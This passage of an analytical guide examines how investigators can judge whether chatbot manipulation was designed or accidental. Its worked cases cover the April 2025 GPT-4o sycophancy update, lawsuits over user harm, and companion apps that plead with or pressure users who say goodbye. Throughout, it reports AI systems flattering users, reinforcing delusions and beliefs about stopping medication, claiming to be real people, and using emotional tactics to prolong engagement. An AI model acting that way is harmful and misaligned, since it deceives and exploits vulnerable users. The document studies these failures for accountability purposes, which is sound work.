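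An American court can go further and let jurors draw an adverse inference, which means presuming that records a company destroyed on purpose were unfavourable to it. Before December 2015, several federal appeal courts allowed this even when the records were lost through carelessness. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that an amended rule ended this practice for electronic records but did not change the law on tangible evidence, so a court may still apply the older approach to a manager's lost paper notebook.

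The rule's drafters reasoned that even gross negligence doesn't logically support the inference that lost evidence was unfavourable, as Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery* reports. A careless company loses helpful and harmful records at about the same rate, so the loss has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is very weak evidence of what the records contained. Deliberate deletion can support the inference. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court, District of Minnesota (2019) found it appropriate to instruct jurors that a bank had intentionally destroyed email backup tapes it knew were harmful. Even then, the inference should be limited to what the missing record could have shown. A deleted dashboard may have shown that pleas raised the number of returning users, but it probably wouldn't have shown who wrote the pleas.

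Some proposals would shift more of the burden of proof to companies. The *EU AI Liability Directive* would have eased that burden for claimants in fault-based claims, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Bant would require a company to prove that a result was accidental if its system ran as it was set up to run. Her example is a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but makes pancakes. Coordinated steps rarely succeed by luck, so we should assume that the cook wanted pancakes until she proves otherwise.

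That reasoning is weaker for a trained model, because training can produce coordinated behaviour that nobody intended. Bant's further point, that failing to correct a repeated error is evidence of intention, applies readily to chatbots. A simpler argument for shifting the burden of proof to the company is that it has the training records and the user doesn't.

### Writing the finding

A finding should make separate statements about the behaviour, its technical cause and what people knew, because the evidence for each may differ in strength. An invented example might read:

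> Between 3 March and 20 June 2026, the app pleaded with adult users in about a quarter of test conversations that ended with a plain goodbye. Fine-tuning on users' ratings more likely than not caused most of these pleas, since the copy of the model saved before that stage rarely produced them. There is clear and convincing evidence that the pleas were a retained side effect from 14 April, because the head of product read a test report describing them that day and approved the next release unchanged. We cannot determine whether they were a foreseen or an unnoticed side effect before then, because the company had deleted the launch file on its normal schedule before anyone complained. We found no sign in the system prompts, rater guidelines or training examples from that earlier period that anyone had asked for the pleas.

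The fourth sentence leaves open whether anyone at the company noticed the pleas before 14 April. A claim that nobody did would need its own evidence, such as testimony from the staff who ran the tests. "Cannot determine" means only that the remaining evidence doesn't favour one origin strongly enough. If a penalty requires knowledge, the regulator probably won't obtain one for the earlier period, but she can still act under a rule that doesn't require it. Naming the missing file also shows a later investigator what would change the finding.

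### Mistaking an accident for a plan, and the reverse

Investigators who mistake a training side effect for designed manipulation usually rely on what the chatbot did. They describe how skilfully it pleaded, how lonely its users were and how much the company earned, but they cite no instruction, warning or decision. All of this could be true even if nobody at the company knew about the pleading. The mistake can also lead the company to rewrite a prompt that didn't cause the pleading and leave in place the training reward that did.

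The signs are different when an investigator has accepted "the model did it" as an excuse. The investigator writes that the behaviour "emerged during training" without saying which data or reward favoured it, who chose them or who saw the results before release. The investigator may also treat a lack of emails as proof of ignorance, even though the company deletes its messages after thirty days. To avoid these mistakes, the investigator can list every decision between the choice of reward and the release, with the name of the person who made it and what that person had read by then.

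A higher standard of proof makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. If an investigator's percentages are reliable and she makes 100 findings of specified behaviour at 60% confidence, she will accuse a company of something it didn't plan in about 40 of them. That error rate may be tolerable when the only result is an order to remove the pleas, but it is much harder to defend when the result is a large fine or a public accusation that named employees set out to manipulate people.

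## Worked case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost at once that it flattered them absurdly, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw it. Outsiders know more about this release than about most because OpenAI and its employees have described how the company decided to go ahead.

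OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, as a post on its website on 2 May 2025. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Neither account can replace the launch file. OpenAI chose what to publish, and an anonymous employee may have a grievance or a colleague to protect. OpenAI's statements against its own interest deserve more weight than those that excuse it. Several employees telling reporters the same thing is better evidence than one, unless they all heard it from the same person.

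### From the new reward signal to the rollback

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

Engineers made many candidate versions, and a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In early 2023, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had begun tracking how often people used the product, though some colleagues didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure.

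OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. That was a strange gap, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Staff also chat with each new model before release, which the company calls "vibe checks", and some of these testers thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and the testers' impressions. According to its post, it launched HH because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called wrong.

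One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes a more worrying exchange. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

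OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend, changed the system prompt late Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours and returned users to GG, a version from late March.

An auditor would want to know how often the model flattered users before and after the update, but OpenAI has published neither figure. Its admission that the update was "noticeably more sycophantic" is enough to show that the behaviour increased. The screenshots show what the flattery looked like, but users shared them because they were extreme.

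### What caused it

People at OpenAI have given three explanations. In its post, the company suggested that several changes had each contributed and had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Staff who examined HH after the launch concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", as Georgetown Law reports.

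All three could be true. Sunday night's change to the system prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. Even if it worked, that wouldn't prove the old prompt had caused the flattery, because a new instruction can suppress a habit the model learned in training. OpenAI has not published the comparisons that would separate the causes, such as tests of HH with the previous system prompt or of a version trained without the thumbs-up signal. It described its explanation as an early assessment.

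The evidence therefore best supports the view that training on user feedback probably contributed a good deal, with an unknown share from the system prompt and the other changes. Each explanation also treats the flattery as a mistake. We would expect the company's staff to say this whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence about intent.

### Whether anyone flagged sycophancy before the launch

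The two accounts conflict most over what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the channel before they describe the launch, but they don't say when the channel was created.

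Both accounts could be literally true. The team may have discussed sycophancy in the channel and used vaguer words in its official feedback. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so a tester who objected to HH's "tone" may have been objecting to the flattery. In that case, OpenAI's sentence would accurately describe the testers' wording but mislead readers about what they had seen. An investigator should ask for the feedback itself, because someone asked whether anyone "flagged sycophancy" could answer based only on whether testers used that word.

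OpenAI also admits in its post that it had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". This weakens its excuse, because the people who received the testers' feedback should have known what an overly pleasing model looked like.

The accounts also describe the successful A/B test differently. OpenAI wrote that users "seemed" to like the model, and mentioned patterns of use only in a general list of what its tests measure. The four employees remembered that users had returned more often, which OpenAI didn't disclose. A company spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the New York Times that OpenAI looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. Users may return for that reason, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and the return rate alone isn't enough to tell which is the reason.

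OpenAI told users on 2 May that they now had an earlier version, GG, with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. GG was one of those updates. It may well have been more balanced than HH, but a user who read OpenAI's post would have thought the problem was over.

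### The classification at each date

| Period | Classification on the public evidence | Missing record that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the A/B test | Unnoticed side effect, with low confidence | Results and comments from the separate test of the thumbs-up signal |
| At launch on 25 April 2025 | Retained side effect, more likely than not | The launch approval, the testers' feedback and the dated Slack messages |
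| After the return to GG | Retained side effect, with fairly high confidence | Sycophancy tests of GG, and any discussion of going back to an older version |
| After GPT-5 in August 2025 | No finding for GPT-5, but still a retained side effect where OpenAI went on offering GPT-4o | Later sycophancy tests, the "Code Orange" memo and the instructions behind the "friendly" personality |

**Before the A/B test.** Nobody has produced an instruction, training example or scoring rule that called for flattery, and the Model Spec discouraged it, so it is unlikely that anyone specified the behaviour. It is harder to decide whether anyone foresaw it.

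Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was recalling a debate that began in 2020 about Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. She warned that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky. This is good evidence that the company had heard the general argument years earlier, but it doesn't show that the people who added the thumbs-up signal in 2025 expected it to make GPT-4o more flattering, even if they knew of the risk.

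A later warning came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". The emails were about versions already in use, so they are better evidence about those versions than about what anyone expected of HH.

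The record that would settle the question may well exist. Since OpenAI tests changes separately, it should have results for a model with the thumbs-up signal as its only change. If someone noted that this model agreed with users too readily, and the company added the signal anyway, the extra flattery in HH was a foreseen side effect.

OpenAI admits that the people who approved the launch knew about the testers' doubts and overrode them. How to classify the launch therefore depends on what those doubts were. If the approvers heard only that something felt off, they had good reason to look further but did not know about the flattery. If they heard that the update praised users excessively, they released it knowing about the flattery.

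The second is more likely because Model Behavior's objections were specific, its job was to judge the chatbot's tone before release, and several employees remember the discussion. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources and the Slack channel has no published date, so it would probably not be "clear and convincing". If the messages began after 25 April, or if nobody involved in the approval had seen them or heard the same complaint, the flattery would again count as an unnoticed side effect.

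A finding should also cover how much the approvers knew. Someone who knows that a chatbot overpraises business ideas may not realise that it will also encourage a person to stop taking medication. OpenAI wrote after the launch that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Nothing public shows that anyone had seen HH do those things before the launch.

For the next three days, OpenAI was no longer choosing to keep the behaviour. It concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable and began to remove it that night.

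Altman's post shows that the head of OpenAI thought more than one recent update was too sycophantic. The company nevertheless made GG the default again because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI therefore knew about a problem and had an alternative, but turned it down for a reason unrelated to flattery. This makes the flattery a retained side effect, even though nobody wanted it for its own sake.

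OpenAI has a reasonable defence for the first few days, when GG was a quick replacement for a worse version. The defence weakens with time, since OpenAI did not release GPT-5, which was less validating, until August. A log of changes to GPT-4o between May and August would show whether OpenAI was reducing the flattery. Tests of GG from the same months would show how sycophantic it was. If it was no more sycophantic than older versions, it would be hard to say that OpenAI had chosen to keep any new flattery.

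This period has had much less publicity than the four days of HH, but it probably matters more. It lasted about three months, and hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week.

Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users said that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again, and for them the earlier classification still applies.

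In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the message. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and customers could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly".

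The memo shows a motive, and everyone who wrote it knew what had happened in April when OpenAI released the version that brought users back. If a later model became more sycophantic because the company was pursuing its target for daily users, it would be hard to call the result unforeseen. But such a target is not itself manipulation. OpenAI could have reached it with faster answers or better search. It had also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and the test results would show whether the flattery came back.

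A user who selects the "friendly" personality has asked for warmth, but not for agreement with everything she believes. If the instructions for that personality were to praise users or avoid contradicting them, the resulting sycophancy would be the first specified behaviour in this history.

### Raine and Brooks

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died on 11 April. ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that his death was the predictable result of deliberate design choices. Around the same time, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In its formal answer in November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, blamed Adam's misuse of the product and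 said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so what the company admitted about the thumbs-up signal cannot explain what ChatGPT told him, unless an earlier version had learned from similar feedback. His parents need records about the versions he used, one of which may have been GG.

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, presents a similar difficulty with dates. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, filed in Los Angeles, Brooks alleges that he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in May 2025, and that over the following weeks it convinced him he had invented a revolutionary kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He says he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times. By his account, he began to doubt the discovery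 only when Google's chatbot, Gemini, put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

Brooks alleges that his crisis was "not a glitch" and that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to be sycophantic to win users' trust and keep them talking. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's admission that it added the thumbs-up signal. But the company had withdrawn the April update by the end of that month, and his crisis began in May. His better argument is that the rollback did not protect him, because this concerns the earlier version and what OpenAI knew when it restored that version.

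The complaint treats memory, humanlike language and sycophancy as parts of one design. Someone at OpenAI certainly decided to switch memory on by default, but that doesn't show that anyone decided ChatGPT should flatter people, even if memory made the flattery more persuasive. Brooks also infers from ChatGPT's replies that OpenAI put session length ahead of safety, but training could have produced the same replies without anyone making that choice.

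Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks:

- ChatGPT eventually listed the harm that Brooks had suffered, such as skipped meals. The complaint presents this as a sign that OpenAI was aware of his condition, but the model had only the text of his conversations, which no employee need have read.
- The complaint credits "OpenAI's own research" with the finding that sycophantic models make people less willing to repair personal conflicts. If OpenAI had done that research, it would help to prove knowledge. The description matches a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which appeared in October 2025, after the events.
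- Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, used the company's own classifiers to analyse more than 200 messages that ChatGPT sent to Brooks. They flagged 83% for excessive validation and 91% for affirming that he was unique. These figures come from one conversation that had gone badly wrong, so they don't measure how ChatGPT usually behaved.

The classifiers are more useful as evidence that OpenAI could have measured the problem. An investigator should find out when the company built them and whether it ran them on GG. When Brooks emailed customer support, an agent replied that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". The reply proves that at least one employee knew about his case by then, though its wording also sounds like a description of an accident.

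Brooks alleges that, given its safety team's warnings, industry research and reports of harm to users, OpenAI "knew or should have known" of severe risks. Proving that OpenAI should have known may be enough for his failure-to-warn claim, though not for punitive damages.

### Florida and the eight states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges unfair and deceptive practices and a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. It describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate users into ever deeper conversations, and calls it reckless at best and wilful at worst. In a press release that day, the office also accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

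Florida's evidence of purpose is mainly what ChatGPT does and what OpenAI gains from it. The chatbot prolongs conversations, and longer conversations bring the company training data and subscriptions. The state also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio would be stronger evidence if the analysis had shown how often "no" was the right answer.

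Apart from OpenAI's public statements, Florida makes its allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. The state therefore still has to prove its claim of deliberate design. Florida also repeats Adler's figures as if they covered all of Brooks's communications with ChatGPT, although the Brooks complaint limits them to a single conversation.

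On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice.

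The states cite whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that OpenAI should have been aware of the dangers. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes the suits' phrase "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct" in its headline. Willfulness and recklessness are different states of mind, and the difference is likely to matter more for the penalties than for establishing a breach.

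*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also quoted a recent interview in which Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. The remark expresses a general view Altman held in October 2026. It may sound damaging to a jury, but it is poor evidence of what he knew about GPT-4o eighteen months earlier.

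Eight complaints should not count as eight separate pieces of evidence. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their suits. The private suits also contain text copied from one another. One paragraph about Allan Brooks's injuries refers to the loss of "her job and apartment", apparently left over from another plaintiff's case.

### OpenAI's replies and the state of the cases

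OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has built in protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect". The reply doesn't address whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on the earlier suits because first filings often leave out much of what happened.

OpenAI has argued more directly about what it knew in a Florida federal lawsuit, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if the court accepts this argument, it won't transfer easily to sycophancy, because OpenAI knew in April 2025 that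 its default model flattered users in general.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic, or on what the company knew. A California court has coordinated many of the private cases into a single proceeding, but that does not settle any facts. Similar claims are also before nine other state courts, in Florida's suit and the eight filed in October, and those courts could reach different conclusions from the same documents.

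Those documents may come out before any trial. In July 2025 Georgetown Law listed what outsiders still needed to learn about the April update, including who had authorised it, which safety measures it had to pass and what internal reports of sycophancy existed. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It demands records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Those terms should cover the Slack channel, the return rates for HH and the discussion that led to GG, if OpenAI still has them.

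## Worked case: companion apps

Companion app makers have disclosed much less about their decisions than OpenAI did about GPT-4o. Outsiders have an audit of how six apps respond when users say goodbye, a leaked set of instructions, an internal rulebook, a few regulatory orders and many court filings. Some of this shows what people at a company asked for or allowed, but most of it shows only what a chatbot wrote.

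### How six apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four rounds of messages with a companion before sending a stock goodbye, such as "It's time for me to head out." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people coded every reply for emotional manipulation.

PolyBuzz answered 59% of goodbyes with manipulation, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, the wellness app, did so in none of its 200 replies. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the share across all 1,200 goodbyes is 31%. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the researchers chose the goodbyes from a list, although the abstract calls the goodbyes "real".

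To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each participant received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Reply used in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
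|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressing the user to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
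| Refusing to let the user go | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | | |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. All five replies made people stay longer than the plain farewell did. The hint of something more made them curious, while several of the others made them angry enough to answer back. Greater enjoyment did not explain the longer stays. In three-quarters of a sample of 250 conversations that continued, participants repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

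Even the strongest reply gained only about 82 seconds, which falls far short of the significant harm that the EU's AI Act requires for its ban. A company with millions of users would still notice the gain in its engagement metrics.

The company might not notice the manipulation from user complaints. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from a fictional app. Those who saw the companion beg the user to stay rated their wish to stop using the app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. Only the refusal to let the user go scored higher, at 74. The "one more thing" reply scored 43. Users therefore object strongly to begging, which gains the company little, but hardly at all to the "one more thing" reply, which keeps them longest.

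### What the difference between apps proves

Flourish had no cases of manipulation in 200 attempts, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that an app's purpose, wellness or retention, influences how it behaves. The result does show that a companion app can handle goodbyes without manipulation, which helps a plaintiff who needs a reasonable alternative design, or a regulator who has to say what "reasonable measures" would achieve.

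Flourish's result is much weaker evidence that anyone at the other five companies asked for pleas, because Flourish differs from them in many ways at once, including its legal form as a public benefit corporation and its lack of paid extras. The most useful comparison is with Replika, because both apps offer one companion made by the company instead of a library of characters. Amateur authors therefore can't have caused Replika's 31%, but that doesn't show which part of the product did.

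The profit motive doesn't predict the rates either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising at the time of the study, but among the five apps that manipulated, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates and Chai had the lowest. The researchers also reached Chai and Flourish through APIs, and Wang and colleagues found that a chatbot can behave differently through an API than in its app.

The mix of tactics is a better clue. If a company had trained its model on how many messages users send after saying goodbye, we would expect hints of something more to dominate, since they produced almost four times as many messages as pleading did. A designer who knew which tactics worked and which annoyed people would also have chosen hints. But the apps used pleading more often than hints, and the most common reply was the mild "You're leaving already?" This mix looks more like a model imitating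 people who are sorry to see somebody go.

This is only a weak argument against design. A company could have rewarded something else, such as users returning the next day. The participants had also known their companion for only 15 minutes, and designers can be wrong about what works. We can't use this evidence to assign any of the four origins to the goodbyes in these five apps.

A company could learn more with little effort by searching its own logs for goodbyes and reading the app's replies. The researchers searched old conversations for 60 common goodbye phrases and found them in about 12% of Flourish's 20,810 conversations. The paper has been public since August 2025 and names five apps. If an investigator can show that someone responsible at the company behind one of those apps read it, any pleas the company left in place afterwards are no longer an unnoticed side effect.

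### Four products and what the evidence supports

For four products, the public evidence includes more than the chatbot's replies. The evidence of purpose is most direct for xAI and least direct for Character.AI.

| Product | Best public evidence of purpose or knowledge | Classification | Record that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ani, from xAI | A reported system prompt | Jealousy is a specified behaviour, if the prompt is genuine | The original prompt, with its dates and authors |
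| Meta AI | Internal rules that Meta confirmed | Romantic talk with children was a foreseen or retained side effect | Drafts of the rules and the comments on them |
| Replika | Intimacy sold by subscription | The paywall is specified, but there is no finding for the pleas | The prompts, and the rules that trigger offers to upgrade |
| Character.AI | Lawsuits, complaints and the founders' remarks | Emotional dependence among minors was a retained side effect from October 2024, with low confidence. There is no finding for the pleas. | Tests the company ran after the first lawsuit |

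### xAI's jealous companion

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok app. The best known is Ani, an anime-style girlfriend. According to press reports that summer, the character's system prompt described a codependent relationship with the user and called for extreme jealousy. If that text is genuine, someone at xAI instructed the character to be jealous.

The prompt's wording became public through copies that users and journalists obtained. A model that prints its instructions can leave parts out or make parts up. Matching copies from unconnected people would be good evidence that the text is real, because a model is unlikely to invent the same long text repeatedly. xAI could settle the question of wording by producing each version of the prompt with its dates, which might also show who wrote it.

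If the prompt is genuine, it proves that xAI specified jealousy, but not quite that it specified manipulation. A user who picks a jealous girlfriend from a menu may want jealousy, and sulking about a rival can be part of the fiction. The case changes if the character also sulks when the user has to go to sleep. If the prompt has no instruction about the user leaving, that sulking would be at least a foreseen side effect, provided the prompt's writer expected it, and it's hard to write "possessive" without expecting something like it.

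We also don't know why the writer wanted a jealous character. The aim may have been to lengthen sessions or just to make the story livelier. The motive would matter for punitive damages, but even on the narrower reading of the AI Act's ban, choosing the technique on purpose is enough.

### Meta's content standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. One rule allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

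Forty-four attorneys general then wrote to Meta and other AI companies. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI* says Meta had "authorized" its assistants to flirt with children as young as eight. "Authorized" is accurate, but it doesn't mean Meta instructed them to. Under the standards, acceptable output was not necessarily ideal or even preferable. A rater who followed them had no reason to mark a romantic reply down, but wasn't told to mark it up.

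The document is still strong evidence of knowledge, because nobody can write a rule about romantic conversations between a chatbot and a child without having thought of them. The behaviour was a foreseen side effect if the author was imagining what the model might do, or a retained one if testers had already seen it and the author was deciding whether to allow it. Drafts and comments would probably show which it was, but the difference doesn't matter under a rule that requires only knowledge.

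Meta's explanation that the examples were a mistake isn't absurd for a 200-page document. But Reuters reported that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. A person can approve a document that long without reading all of it, so an investigator should ask who read that rule and whether anyone objected.

Reuters also found that the standards didn't prohibit chatbots from telling users that they were real people. It reported that one of Meta's chatbots had assured a cognitively impaired man in New Jersey that it was real and invited him to visit. He fell on the way and died. A missing rule is weaker evidence than an explicit permission, because it may mean that nobody had thought of the problem. An investigator would need a test result or a complaint from before the man's death to call the deception foreseen or retained.

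### Replika's paid intimacy

Replika's maker, Luka, let people chat with a companion as a friend for free and charged for romance and erotic role-play. Luka decided where to put the paywall and what to charge, so the paywall is a specified feature. Selling intimacy to adults who want it isn't manipulation by itself, any more than selling romance novels is.

The timing of an upgrade offer could make it manipulative. In January 2025, advocacy groups complained to the FTC that Replika pushed users towards paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. If the app shows a payment screen at such moments, a programmer wrote the rule that triggers it, and an investigator can ask for that rule. If the companion brings up upgrading in its own words, the cause may be a prompt, or training that rewarded purchases. Luka, the company that makes Replika, was not among the seven companies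 that received the FTC's September 2025 orders on companion chatbots.

The main regulatory response came from Italy, where the data protection authority ordered Luka in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million because Luka lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data, gave users inadequate privacy information and had no effective age checks. The authority could establish all of this without asking why the companion behaved as it did, so its decisions are not evidence that Luka manipulated anyone on purpose. They do protect some of the same people as a ban on manipulation would.

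Luka removed erotic role-play at about the time of the Italian order. Users reacted with something like grief, according to earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite, and within weeks the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. The episode shows that Luka could switch off a whole kind of conversation, so it would be hard for the company to claim now that it has no control over how its companion says goodbye. Nothing public shows whether Luka knew about the goodbyes. Regulators writing an order should also consider that suddenly changing a companion can hurt the people the order is meant to protect.

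### Who writes a Character.AI character

Character.AI users can create a character by giving it a name, a description and some sample dialogue. The company's model then predicts what such a character would say next. By August 2025 the platform reportedly had more than 100 million characters. The company made many of them itself. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), it did so to follow demand and market trends, including for holiday and brand marketing.

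A plea from one of these characters may therefore come from both the character's creator and the company. If a teenager wrote that a character "can't bear to be alone", she specified the clinginess, and the company supplied a model that acts on the description. An auditor could separate the two influences by creating several plain characters whose descriptions contain nothing about affection or loneliness, much as she would test a product with and without its system prompt. If they plead as often as the popular characters, the cause lies with the company. De Freitas and colleagues tested only popular characters, so their 26.5% figure combines both influences.

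Authorship also matters because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Kentucky argues that the law doesn't apply because the company controls the model's training, filters and reinforcement learning, and the harmful words come from its own system. That is a good argument for treating the company as the author of the words. But it doesn't show what the company intended, because every AI company controls its training, including those whose models pick up habits that nobody wanted.

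### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become attached to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters. The chatbots had sexual conversations with him, and one encouraged him to talk only to it. Garcia alleged that the product was defective and that its makers had failed to warn users.

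In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

The ruling matters for design-defect claims, which don't depend on anyone's purpose. It doesn't prove why the characters behaved as they did, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence.

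### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky sued the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, that same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the complaint has five counts and seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. The company's state of mind will therefore affect the size of any penalty. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of the counts by 7 December.

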